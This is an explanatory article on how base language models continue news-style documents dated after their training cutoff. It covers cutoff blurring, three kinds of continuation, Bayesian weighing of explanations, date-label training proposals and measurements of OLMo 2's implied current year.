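# How base language models continue documents dated after their training cutoff

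## Base models, training cutoffs and three ways to continue a future-dated document

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a fragment of a word or part of a number). During pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A base model has gone through only this stage. It has not been trained to follow instructions or act as an assistant, so it can only continue the text it is given.

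A base model's training cutoff is the date of the latest documents in its training text. A user can still prompt the model with a document dated years after the cutoff, such as a newspaper page from 2035 or the minutes of a meeting that has not happened yet. The training text has no record of 2035, so it is not obvious what predicting the next token means for such a document. The continuation might describe new events that would be plausible in 2035, describe old events under the new date, or show that the document is a forecast or a story written earlier. Few researchers have tested base models on this directly.

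### From probabilities to text

To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the document and repeats. Two runs from the same opening therefore usually diverge within a sentence or so. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token.

Researchers can also use the same probabilities to score existing text. The usual score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave each token in turn.

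*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a base model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which people write pages, scrapers collect them, and developers filter the result and split it into tokens. In this comparison, a base model predicts the contents of a particular collection of documents about the world, including the collection's gaps and oddities.

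Most people never use a base model. Developers usually train it further on example instructions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often with reinforcement learning as well, which rewards the answers they prefer. Models trained this way are called post-trained models, and they include all the familiar chat assistants.

### Why the cutoff is blurred

Coverage of events in the training text usually tapers off before the cutoff date, partly because people keep writing about an event for years. When collection stops, last month's election has a few weeks' worth of pages about it, while an election from a decade ago has ten years' worth. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year follows the word "In" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023. The most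 frequent year was 2008 in the data for the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the data for the second. These early peaks are only rough evidence of a lag, because they probably also reflect which pages the developers chose to keep.

The lag shows up in what the models write. The same researchers gave base versions of OLMo 2 sentences to complete, such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". The sentences covered 18 recurring events and offices, each worded three ways. Of the completions, 4% were correct as of 2023, 81% were outdated, and 15% had never been correct.

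Sources in the training data also end at different dates. OLMo 2's developers give December 2023 as the base model's cutoff, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports that in the corpus for the first stage of pretraining, the last documents from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, are from November 2022.

Much of the web data comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Its timestamps record when its software fetched a page, which may be long after the page was written. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They point out that a page from a 2015 crawl may date from the 1990s. They still filtered by crawl date because a page can't be crawled before it exists, so the filter excludes text written after the cutoff.

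Crawlers also revisit old addresses. The crawl that Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) announced in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* contains 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion have addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The rest, about two thirds, come from addresses visited before. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained in a mailing-list thread, *Question about the process of crawling* (2023), that the schedule for revisits depends on each address's score. A revisit may collect new text, as with a newspaper's front page, or the same article as five years earlier.

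*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that developers report from the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a given source when tested. The effective cutoff is often earlier. For example, the developers of the RedPajama models included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of the Wikipedia text in their training data matched versions from before that year. Web crawls had brought in old copies, and deduplication software had missed many of them, some of which differed only in white space or citation numbers. The makers of another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org, but their data still contained Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied.

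### Later dates in old text

The corpus contains no documents from after the cutoff, except a few included by mistake, but it contains many later dates. Many of these come from schedules of elections, bond maturities, patent expiries and sporting events. Van Adrichem and colleagues give "In 2025 there is an election scheduled" as an example of a present-tense verb that refers to the future, and any model with a cutoff in 2023 will have been trained on plenty of text about the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. Other dates come from forecasts, such as government budgets and projections of population and sea level, and from science fiction, games, film scripts and April Fools' jokes. Some are errors, such as 2032 typed for 2023 or a date from a server whose clock is wrong.

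Every document in the training corpus was written before the cutoff, so the corpus contains no news reports written in 2035. Where a document mentions that year, the writer was planning, predicting, pretending or mistaken. A news header dated 2035 therefore combines a layout that nearly always precedes a plain past-tense report with a date that nearly always appears in a plan, a forecast or a story. The training text almost never puts the two together. Whether the continuation should follow the layout or the date depends on which is more probable.

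### One headline, three continuations

Take a model whose training text ends in December 2023, and give it this invented header:

> THE HARBOR LEDGER
> Wednesday, 13 December 2028
> Fed announces rate decision at last meeting of the year
> WASHINGTON —

The three continuations that follow are also invented, for illustration; no model wrote them. One possibility is extrapolation, in which the text goes on with new events or changes that would be plausible at the stated date:

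> The Federal Reserve cut its benchmark rate by a quarter point on Wednesday, to a range of 2.5 to 2.75 percent, after the autumn dock strike pushed unemployment up for a third month. "We waited as long as we could," said Chair Dana Whitlock, who took office in the spring.

Another is recycling, in which events or facts from the training period reappear under the new date:

> The Federal Reserve left its benchmark rate unchanged on Wednesday, in a range of 5.25 to 5.5 percent, for the third meeting in a row. Chair Jerome Powell said officials had begun to discuss when to lower it.

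The text may also take a speculative framing, and continue as a forecast, a piece of fiction or an imagined scenario from before the stated date:

> We asked four economists to imagine this headline five years from now. If inflation settles near 2 percent, the Fed could be holding its rate at around 3 percent by late 2028, whoever is chair by then.

An extrapolated passage reports specific things that do not occur in the training text, here a strike, a rate and an official, in the past tense as news. These details need only be plausible, and the passage remains an extrapolation whatever the real Federal Reserve does in December 2028. The recycled passage is easier to catch because a reader can check that the rate, the chair and the run of three meetings all belong to 13 December 2023. Recycled material can also come from well before the final months of the training data. The same header could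 just as well bring back the December 2008 cut to near zero.

Speculative framing shows in words such as "could" and "imagine", in a narrator, or in an open admission that the writer is looking ahead. The word "will" is a weaker sign, because a genuine article from 2028 would also contain it ("the committee will meet again in January"). It suggests speculation when it refers to something that, by the header's date, is already happening or past. Similarly, "today" suggests speculation when it refers to the real present instead of the header's date. Hubinger and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" this way when given a prompt with a future date, though GPT-3.5 is a post-trained model.

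A single sample often doesn't show which kind of continuation it is. If the recycled passage had ended after "left its benchmark rate unchanged on Wednesday", it would have fitted 2023 and 2028 equally well. Much of the news is like this, because central banks, parliaments and football leagues do similar things every year. A continuation can also mix kinds, for example with Powell still chairing the Fed and a new dock strike. A novel set in 2028 can open with the same words as the extrapolated report, and the only sign that it is fiction may be a chapter heading ten pages later.

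Invented names don't prove that a model is extrapolating. When Yan and colleagues asked their model with the 2024 cutoff about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, it gave a confident but wrong description, even though the question contained no date. Outdated facts don't show how a model treats a future date either, since the base versions of OLMo 2 gave outdated answers to most of the "most recent" prompts even without a future year in them.

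Removing the randomness from sampling does not help much. Hubinger and colleagues found that davinci, an OpenAI base model, tended to produce repetition and memorized sequences at temperature zero. A memorized news story under a 2028 header looks like recycling, but the sampling setting may have caused it. A fair test needs many samples, both with the future date and with the same header dated within the training period. Only the difference between the two sets is evidence of the future date's effect.

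### Leakage, post-training and misstated cutoffs

Three confounds recur in the evidence on future-dated text, and each can make one kind of continuation pass for another.

Leakage is text from after a model's supposed cutoff that has entered its training data or its prompt. Where it occurs, apparent extrapolation may be recall. Experimenters most easily overlook leakage through the prompt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that system prompts, which an operator places before the user's text, can reveal later information even when the developer has stated the cutoff correctly. Later information can also enter through further training. Yan and colleagues decided against existing instruction datasets for their dated models because people or recent language models had written the answers, and knowledge from after the cutoff is hard to find and remove from them.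 They built their own datasets from each year's documents and limited each question and answer to the content of its source document plus a fixed list of connecting words.

Post-training is a confound even without leakage. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every year in OLMo 2's instruction data by a fixed number, and the current year given by the resulting models shifted by about the same amount. On the "most recent" questions, the post-trained versions declined to answer 54% of the time, while the base versions never declined. So an assistant's objection that it cannot know about 2028 is evidence about its post-training, but very weak evidence about what the base model would have written under the same header. The GPT-3.5 observations of Hubinger and colleagues have this problem, as they acknowledge.

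A misstated cutoff changes which dates count as the future. Developers publish the date to warn users that later facts may be unreliable, not to set a boundary for experiments. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the real cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one, and some developers, including Mistral, state none. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists two dates from the developer's own sources for Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 and 22 August 2024. Asking a base model does not resolve such conflicts because, according to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), it cannot report its own cutoff, and prompting mixes up what a model knows with how well it follows instructions.

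If a model's real cutoff is later than the stated one, recall looks like extrapolation. If its training text becomes sparse well before the stated date, a prompt from inside the supposed training period may behave like a future-dated one. Accurate cutoffs also differ between models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) treats puzzles posted from 1 May 2026 onwards as new, which holds for six of the nine models it tests, according to their developers' dates. The developers of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 state a June 2026 cutoff, so those models' training data may include the puzzles. A model's release date is a firmer limit because its parameters normally stay fixed after release, though an operator can still add later facts through the system prompt.

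## What a text predictor should infer from a date after its cutoff

Even if the cutoff is exact and no later text has leaked into the training data, it is not obvious what an ideal text predictor should write under a newspaper header from 2028. Hubinger and colleagues took up this question while looking for safe ways to get useful research out of language models. One idea was to prompt a model with a page dated 2050 from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If the model continued with its best estimate of that page, researchers could read ideas decades early. The group's best guess is that current models mostly do not do this.

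### A prompt is an observation

The argument compares predicting text to predicting a camera's images. If a camera guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief is going to take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is an image of a diamond. The predictor has to match the image, whatever is in the vault. A base model likewise has to match the collected text, whether or not it is true.

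A predictor treats a prompt as text that has been recorded, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. The words "Wednesday, 13 December 2028" at the top of a page limit the possibilities to documents that open with those words, but they don't establish that the year is 2028. Several processes could have put them there: a newspaper in 2028, a novelist in 2019, or a web editor who mistyped the year in 2023. Similarly, the words "New York Times" may appear above an article from that paper or a parody of one. A web address attached to the text would be better evidence, but someone could have faked or mislabelled that too.

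To continue the page, an ideal predictor infers which situations could have produced the header, then uses them to predict the next words. The result depends on what else the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a text reporting that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to be near his family. A model whose training data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area would have to infer another reason, such as an earthquake.

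When a document has a dated header, a base model has to infer from the text who wrote it and when. Developers normally shuffle the training documents, so the model may get a page from 2019 just after one from 2022. It learns to predict later words from earlier words, but it isn't regularly trained to predict later years from earlier years. By contrast, a program that predicts a camera's frames always predicts the future from the past, because the frames arrive in chronological order.

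### A later world or a counterfactual present

A model given an unlikely document could infer a course of events leading to a later time when the document is ordinary, or it could continue as if someone in the present had written it anyway. Hubinger and colleagues call the second a counterfactual present. For a document with a 2028 header, this would mean that someone in the training period had typed 2028 at the top of the page.

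There is a decent case for inferring that the document really comes from the later date. Training text comes from many different dates, so it wouldn't be very surprising if the collection included some text from a slightly later one. The model also has no reliable record of when collection stopped. It can only infer this from the documents, which don't show a sharp cutoff because coverage thins out over the final months. Hubinger and colleagues add that developers may take a model pretrained on text up to 2021 and train it further on text from 2022. If the model's "camera" covers that further training, the model should expect later dates.

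However, the model has never had to predict a page written after its cutoff. Suppose a document claims to solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. Researchers decades from now might well write one, but the model will continue it as their work only if it gives some probability to text from their time being in the collection. It may give a higher probability to someone having produced the solution today, unlikely as that is. Hubinger and colleagues' informal trials on GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, also suggested that it predicts text from the present, though they say direct evidence is hard to get without tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

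The arguments for treating a later date as real are strongest close to the cutoff. Uncertainty about when data collection stopped can explain a date some months past the cutoff, and further training on newer text can explain perhaps a year or two, but neither gives much reason to expect a page written in 2050.

The inference also depends heavily on what the model has learned to treat as its source of text. Hubinger and colleagues describe a target something like "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". A model with this target can only treat a header dated 2028 as an oddity from within that period, whereas a model whose target has no end date would treat it as part of a normal page from a website that is still running. They also consider a "general inductor", a model that spreads its probability over many hypotheses about where its text comes from and reweights them as the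 text goes on. They suspect that this is the simplest thing for a predictive model to learn. All three kinds of model could predict the training text equally well.

Adam Jermyn, one of the co-authors, had earlier been more optimistic. In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, he assumed that a model can generalize to futures consistent with its training data, but not to altered pasts. He suggested that a model asked for a history without industrialization might still include aeroplanes, because its training data is full of them. However, he was assuming a model that learns to predict later observations from earlier ones, which shuffled pretraining does not teach. His worry about aeroplanes also applies to future dates, since a tendency to reproduce familiar material would fill a page from 2035 with the events of 2023. In *Training goals for large language models*, Johannes Treutlein,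 another co-author, considered only models of text and left out predicting the future, because he could picture the training for text models more concretely.

Hubinger and colleagues do not say which behaviour would be more useful. A model limited to the present won't produce work that nobody alive could do, but one that predicts what will be written in 2050 may reproduce the writing of AI systems that exist by then, including ones with bad intentions.

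### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how much the distance from the cutoff matters. There are three explanations for a header with a future date. The page may be a genuine later document (G), speculation or fiction that someone wrote earlier (S), or an older document with the wrong date (M, for misdated). For a header h, the probability of the first is

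P(G | h) = w(G) / (w(G) + w(S) + w(M)), where w(G) = P(G) × P(h | G),

and the other two work the same way. Each weight multiplies how common that kind of document is in the collection, as far as the model can infer, by how often such a document opens with this header. Only the ratios between the weights matter. The weights in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Header | Weights (G, S, M) | Genuine | Speculative | Misdated |
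|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month past the cutoff | 100, 1, 4 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Ten years past the cutoff | 0.01, 5, 1 | 0.2% | 83% | 17% |
| Ten years past, with a realistic web address and byline | 0.5, 5, 50 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |

For a date one month past the cutoff, the most likely explanation by far is that the page is genuine. Collection may well have run a few weeks longer than the text suggests, and few people write stories or forecasts about next month in the form of a news report. For a date ten years past the cutoff, a genuine page would require collection to have continued for a decade without leaving any other trace in the data, whereas forecasters and novelists often choose dates about ten years ahead. Large dating errors are rarer than small ones, so the weight for misdated pages also falls, but only to a quarter of its value at one month.

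The model's distribution over the next words is then an average over the three explanations:

P(next | h) = P(G | h) P(next | h, G) + P(S | h) P(next | h, S) + P(M | h) P(next | h, M).

Random sampling in effect selects an explanation for the date and produces text that fits it. A thousand samples under the ten-year header would give about 830 pieces of speculation, about 170 old stories under a new date, and two attempts at a real report from the future.

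The three explanations roughly match speculative framing, recycling and extrapolation. The match can fail when a novelist writes a page dated 2035 that reports invented events in the past tense. A reader would class the page as extrapolation, but it would be a poor guide to the model's estimate of 2035, because novelists usually want something dramatic to have happened and most real news is undramatic.

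The last row of the table adds a realistic web address and a reporter's byline. Suppose these details are 50 times more likely on a genuine or misdated page than on a speculative one, because genuine and misdated pages both come from real newspapers. The probability of speculation then drops to 9%. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to the misdated explanation, which was already 100 times more likely than the genuine one and fits the new details equally well. So a prompt writer who adds authentic detail to get a real prediction mostly gets old news. Even the weekday in the Harbor Ledger header doesn't distinguish a genuine page from a misdated one, because 13 December was a Wednesday in 2023 as well as in 2028.

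To separate genuine pages from misdated ones, the prompt has to contain something that an old page could not. Suppose the article refers to the result of a 2031 election, and that such a reference is a thousand times less likely on a misdated page than on a genuine or speculative one. The weights become 0.5 for genuine, 5 for speculative and 0.05 for misdated. The misdated explanation falls to about 1% and the genuine one rises to 9%, but speculation is back at 90%, because a novelist can mention a 2031 election as easily as a reporter can. The prompt therefore needs plenty of later events to make misdating less likely, and plenty of realistic detail to make fiction less likely.

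Hubinger and colleagues suggest something similar for telling real research from jokes and fiction. They would add the observations that the document appeared on several different days, that it did not go up on 1 April, that reliable outlets covered it, and that known researchers signed statements about it. In principle, enough of these observations would make it most likely that the document is genuine, even if it is dated ten years after the cutoff.

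Hubinger and colleagues also point out that the page could be a prompt, an explanation the table leaves out. Recent web text contains many examples of people prompting language models. A very unlikely but carefully documented page from 2035 fits the explanation that someone wrote it to get a prediction out of a model, and so does every realistic detail added to it. In that case, the most likely continuation may be more of the prompt. The model would be right to infer that the page is a prompt, because everything a user types into it is a prompt written after the cutoff. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can hide this from a capable model. They put more hope in a model that recognizes the prompt and still predicts what would follow if the page were real, but they are quite uncertain whether training produces such a model.

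### What pretraining leaves open

All of this assumes that a base model weighs explanations against each other, but pretraining only lowers the loss and does not guarantee that. Suppose two models assign identical probabilities to every document in the corpus and differ only on realistic news headers from 2035, where one extrapolates and the other repeats the news of 2023. The corpus contains no such headers, so both models have the same loss, and the training objective gives no reason to prefer either. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that if we know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, its behaviour on unfamiliar input could be anything.

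The training corpus contains speculative and misdated pages, which constrain how the model continues similar documents, but it contains no genuine pages from after the cutoff. How the model continues a sober news report dated 2035 therefore also depends on the network's design, the details of the optimization and, to some extent, chance.

Hubinger and colleagues offer hidden states and backward inference as a way of thinking about models, not as an empirical finding. Tests of how language models update on evidence give this picture mixed support. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compares several ways for language models to update their probabilities. Some came close to Bayes' rule, while others followed learned heuristics, which often did better on tasks that used the updated probabilities. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models' probabilities about the world are wrong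 to begin with. The tests did not involve dates, but they suggest reading the table as a description of what would be reasonable to infer, which models may or may not do.

A model may also recycle old news under a later date simply because it gives the date almost no weight. A date takes up only a few tokens, and the headline beside it is usually a much better guide to the next sentence. Such a model will write 2023 news under any year, and a single sample from it looks the same as one from a model that has inferred that the date is a typo.

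Many samples could distinguish a model that ignores the date from one that treats it as an error. If the model ignores the date, its continuations should match the ones it writes when the header has no year. If it treats the date as an error, its continuations should depend on the year given. A header dated 2033 should produce many continuations that fit 2023, and one dated 2034 should produce many that fit 2014, because in each case one wrong digit explains the date.

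### Training in time order

Hubinger and colleagues think it quite likely that developers could train models to generalize to the future, even if models don't do so by default. One of their proposals is to train on text in chronological order instead of shuffling it, so that the model always has to predict text newer than anything it has seen. A document dated just after the text seen so far would then nearly always be genuine, and the loss would reward the model for treating it as genuine. Continuing a document dated shortly after the cutoff would be the same task the model had practiced throughout training.

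The weakness of training on finely ordered text is that the gap between what the model has seen and what it must predict is always short, perhaps a day. Longer gaps provide far fewer examples: ten years of text contain 120 separate gaps of one month but only two of five years. A model trained this way has good reason to treat next month's date as real, but hardly any practice with a date ten years away. Hubinger and colleagues reply that if a model can reliably predict a short way ahead, developers can probably iterate on that to reach further, though they accept that success over long periods is less certain. If iteration means feeding the model its own predictions, each step would build on text that the model made up, and errors would accumulate.

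Some evidence suggests that explicit training on this task works on a small scale. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* defines the task as modelling future texts from a dated history of earlier ones. Its models, which add information about time to pretrained language models, beat strong baselines that lacked it. Because these models were trained specifically for the task, the result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining teaches it.

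### Labels for date and web address

The other proposal keeps the shuffled order but labels each training document with its date and web address, set between special markers. A user could then ask for a document with a 2035 date and the address of a reliable newspaper. Hubinger and colleagues would insert the labels at random points in the text, an idea they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Because some labels would follow part or all of the text, the model would also learn to predict the label from the text. A researcher could give it an unlabelled page, add the opening marker and see which date and source the model gives the highest probability.

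Accurate date labels would help a great deal with the ten-year header. A story written in 2015 and set in 2035 would carry the label 2015, and so would a 2015 article whose website printed the wrong year. A document labeled 2035 would therefore very likely have been written in 2035.

Labels are never perfectly accurate, though. Most web pages don't come with a trustworthy date, and software that guesses one may copy the year printed on the page. If that happens to one document in a thousand, the illustrative weights for speculative and misdated pages fall from 5 and 1 to 0.005 and 0.001, the genuine weight stays at 0.01, and the genuine explanation has a probability of about 63%. At one document in a hundred, that probability is only 14%. Even a small rate of mislabelling can make the genuine explanation unlikely, because a real page from ten years past the cutoff is very improbable.

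For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training, and to make that commitment as clear to the model as they can. If the model has learned to predict only training documents, a false label in a prompt would then do no harm, because none of those documents had one. They note that this fails if the model has learned to continue any text that resembles its training data, because such text would include prompts with made-up labels.

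Date labels don't remove the gap in the training loss either. No training document has the label 2035, so the model's response to that label still depends on how it generalizes. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) tested a simple date label, a time prefix in front of each training text.

### Checking that dates and texts agree

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, develops the idea of labels further in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. When he asks ChatGPT, a post-trained model, for plausible news articles from 2030, he can't tell whether the text extrapolates from the underlying statistics, follows science-fiction conventions, or is shaped to please the user. He would rather train a model on documents with explicit labels and then condition on "news article" and "2030". He concedes that this model could still draw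 on science fiction, because it would have no training examples from 2030.

Knowing how text depends on the year and how it depends on the document type is not enough to determine how it depends on both together, so the training has to include combinations of labels. The model also must not infer anything from which labels are present. In Demski's example, if most documents with an author label are academic papers, naming any author will push the text towards academic prose. Similarly, if most documents with a reliable date were news reports, a date alone would push the text towards news.

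Demski's main addition is to train in both directions. From one dated document, developers can make an exercise in inferring the date from the text and another in writing the text from the date. A model can be good at both and still contradict itself, for instance if it writes an article for 2019 and then dates that article to 2016. Bayes' rule links the two directions:

P(text | date) = P(date | text) × P(text) / P(date).

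The model's writing exercise supplies the left side of the equation. Its dating exercise, a general model of unlabeled text, and a general distribution over dates supply the right side. Demski proposes adding a training penalty for any disagreement between the two sides. He suggests basing the penalty on something like KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

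One commenter on the post objected that a model often can't recover a date from the text it predicted for that date. If the date is 10 January 2026 and the task is to write the day of the week and the phase of the moon, the right text is "Saturday, Last Quarter". No model could recover the date from that, and the commenter did not see why this should count as a failure. The objection applies to a test that requires the original date, but not to Demski's penalty, which compares distributions. The last quarter falls on a Saturday about twice a year, so a consistent model would spread its probability over all of those dates, as Bayes' rule does.

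For dates past the cutoff, the check could expose recycled news. If a model writes the news of 2023 when asked for an article from 2033, and then dates that article to 2023, the requested and estimated dates don't match. The check could also expose speculation, since the model should estimate a date near 2015 for a story set in 2033 but written in the style of 2015.

The model can reduce the penalty either by writing something new for 2033 or by learning to date the news of 2023 to 2033, and the penalty doesn't specify which. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this either, because no training document is labeled 2033. P(date | text) and P(date) are therefore both close to zero, and training has never constrained their ratio, which is supposed to make some texts more typical of 2033 than others. Applying the penalty only to dates within the training period would avoid the false solution, but would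 again depend on the model staying consistent for later years. Demski wrote up the proposal so that others could run the experiments.

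## The current year implied by a model's verb tenses and by its direct answers

It is an open theoretical question whether a base model treats a page from 2035 as real. Researchers can more easily measure which year the model's text implies is the present. If that year is close to the cutoff, a page from 2035 is in the model's future, unless the date at the top of the page changes the implied year.

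Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's implied current year in two ways. They recorded which verb tense the model puts after a given year, and they prompted it to state the current year. Post-trained versions of OLMo 2 give nearly the same year on both tests. The base versions come within a year of their cutoff on the tense test, but their direct answers are scattered and mostly too early.

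### Reading the year from the verb

The prompt for the tense test is "In [year] there", which nearly always leads to a verb. English writers use "was" or "were" for a year that is over, and "is", "are" or "will" for one that is under way or still to come. The researchers ran the prompt for each year y in a range such as 1950 to 2050 and added up the probabilities in each group:

past(y) = p(was) + p(were)
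future(y) = p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

The associative current year is the first year for which past(y) < future(y). The future(y) group includes present-tense forms because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events. Averaged over the years, the five verbs together received more than 90% of the probability in every base model tested, so ignoring other words discards little probability.

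In an example with invented probabilities, a model has a December 2023 cutoff. After "In 2018 there", it gives 0.62 to "was", 0.30 to "were" and 0.05 to "will", "is" and "are" together. The past forms total 0.92, so the implied writer is looking back on 2018. After "In 2028 there", it gives 0.58 to "will", 0.16 to "is", 0.14 to "are" and 0.08 to the two past forms together. The other three verbs total 0.88, so the implied writer is looking ahead to 2028. If the past forms are more likely than the other verbs for 2023, by 0.52 to 0.42, but less likely for 2024, by 0.30 to 0.64, the associative current year is 2024.

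### Results for thirteen base models

The table lists results and developers' cutoffs for 13 base models. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last column uses a version of the prompt that includes the month, "In [year] [month] there".

| Base model | Cutoff | Associative year | Month-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
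| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
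| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The associative year differs from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. A method that estimates the cutoff from a model's perplexity on successive versions of Wikipedia articles is off by 2.71 years on the same models.

These averages make the test look a little better than it is, because all the cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023 and answering "2023" for every model would be off by only 1.15 years on average. The lack of overlap between the two groups is more informative. The five models with 2020 cutoffs give 2019 or 2020, and the eight with 2023 cutoffs give 2021 to 2024.

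The implied year is too early for eight of the models and too late for only one, probably because the training data covers recent months thinly. A corpus that stops in early 2023 contains several years of plans and forecasts for 2022, but only a year or so of writing that looks back on it. The future tense can therefore still be more common than the past tense for a year that is already over.

The month-level prompt has an average error of 0.75 years, and OLMo 2 7B accounts for over half of the total error. The small change in wording from the year-only prompt to the month-level prompt moves this model's apparent present from 2024 to January 2029, 61 months after its cutoff. The other twelve models are off by less than five months on average. The word order may be part of the cause of OLMo 2 7B's error, since few people write "In 2024 January there", but OLMo 2 1B was off by only a month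 on the same prompt.

Other wordings gave steadier results. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried six more templates, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and counted verbs from a dictionary instead of only five. They also tested twelve sentences that put the tense before the year, such as "The mood [was/is] celebratory in [year]". In both tests, the model's preference moved from past to present around the cutoff. Both versions of the reversed sentences became more probable as the year approached the cutoff and then dropped sharply, so a sentence that mentions a later year is improbable in either tense.

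The choice of tense seems to depend on the year itself, not on knowledge of when events happen. The researchers replaced the year with 29 phrases for events between 2010 and 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 favored the past tense for all of them, including events after the cutoff. Such phrases probably come mostly from accounts written afterwards, which would favor the past tense whatever the event. A model continuing a page that names a later event without giving its year may therefore use the past tense, even though it would write "will" after the year in digits.

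### How the pretraining data sets the year

OLMo 2's developers published its training data and copies of the model from different points in training, which makes it possible to track how the associative year changed. Pretraining used a large general web corpus, then a smaller, higher-quality mix. The 1B model's associative year was 2021 at the end of the web stage and 2023 at the end of the second stage. For the 7B model, the years were 2022 and 2024. The associative year stayed nearly constant within each stage and barely changed during post-training.

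Van Adrichem and colleagues then sampled the data from each stage and counted how often each verb followed the exact words "In [year] there". The associative year calculated from these counts is 2020 for the web stage and 2024 for the second stage. Counting verbs anywhere in the same sentence as "in [year]" gives 2017 and 2023. Both methods give a later year for the second stage, as the models do.

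The counts also predict the models' tense probabilities year by year. The cross-entropy between the exact-phrase counts and the models was 0.34 to 0.36, where lower values mean closer agreement. It was 0.12 to 0.40 higher for counts that ignored the year.

The associative year is much later than 2008 and 2010, the years that appear most often in the corpus. People still write about 2008 often, but almost always in the past tense. The associative year depends on the ratio between the tenses, and the past tense stops dominating only for years near the end of the data.

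This evidence is strong but observational. Nobody retrained a model on pretraining data with altered dates, and the second stage changed the mix of sources as well as their age. Still, a table of word counts closely approximates the models' behavior, so there is no need to assume that they infer the date in a subtler way.

*Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) tested post-trained models on questions such as "What is the year after 2010?", with 400 questions for each 20-year period. A version of Google's T5 model fine-tuned to answer questions was exactly right on 47.5% of questions about 2000 to 2020, but only 23.5% of those about 2020 to 2040. It did no better on most of the twentieth century, so the weakness was not specific to future years. Tan and colleagues suggest that frequency is the cause, since recent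 years probably appear most often in the training text, and T5's vocabulary has one token for "2014" but needs two for "2021". ChatGPT answered every question about 2020 to 2040 correctly.

### Prompting the model to state the year

The direct test uses ten prompts whose natural next word is a year. For base models, these are unfinished texts, such as "Today, the year is" and "Write a story. Story: The year is". Post-trained models get instructions to give the year. The declarative current year is the average of the ten answers at temperature zero, rounded to a whole year. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

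| OLMo 2 version | Declarative year | Standard deviation across prompts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1B, after the web stage | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4.3% |
| Base 7B, after the web stage | 2016 | 3.7 years | 5.0% |
| Base 1B, after both stages | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6.1% |
| Base 7B, after both stages | 2016 | 3.8 years | 5.7% |
| Post-trained 1B | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Post-trained 7B | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% |

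The base models' answers fall between their most frequently mentioned years and their cutoff. After supervised fine-tuning, all ten prompts produce 2023, with about ten times the confidence, and later post-training barely changes the answer.

Low confidence is a reasonable result for a base model. "Today, the year is" could open a document from any year in the corpus, so a good text predictor should spread its probability over many years. A story prompt could just as well continue with 1843. The base results therefore don't show that the model lacks information about its own period, because these prompts don't give a text predictor reason to use that information.

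An experiment supports this reading. Van Adrichem and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, and fine-tuned the base 1B model on the rest. The resulting model gave a year on nine of the ten prompts, always 2021, with an average confidence of 19%. The fine-tuning examples contained no years, so the answer must have come from pretraining. Learning to answer questions was enough to make the model give a consistent, fairly recent year, and the dates in the normal fine-tuning data account for the remaining two years and much of the confidence.

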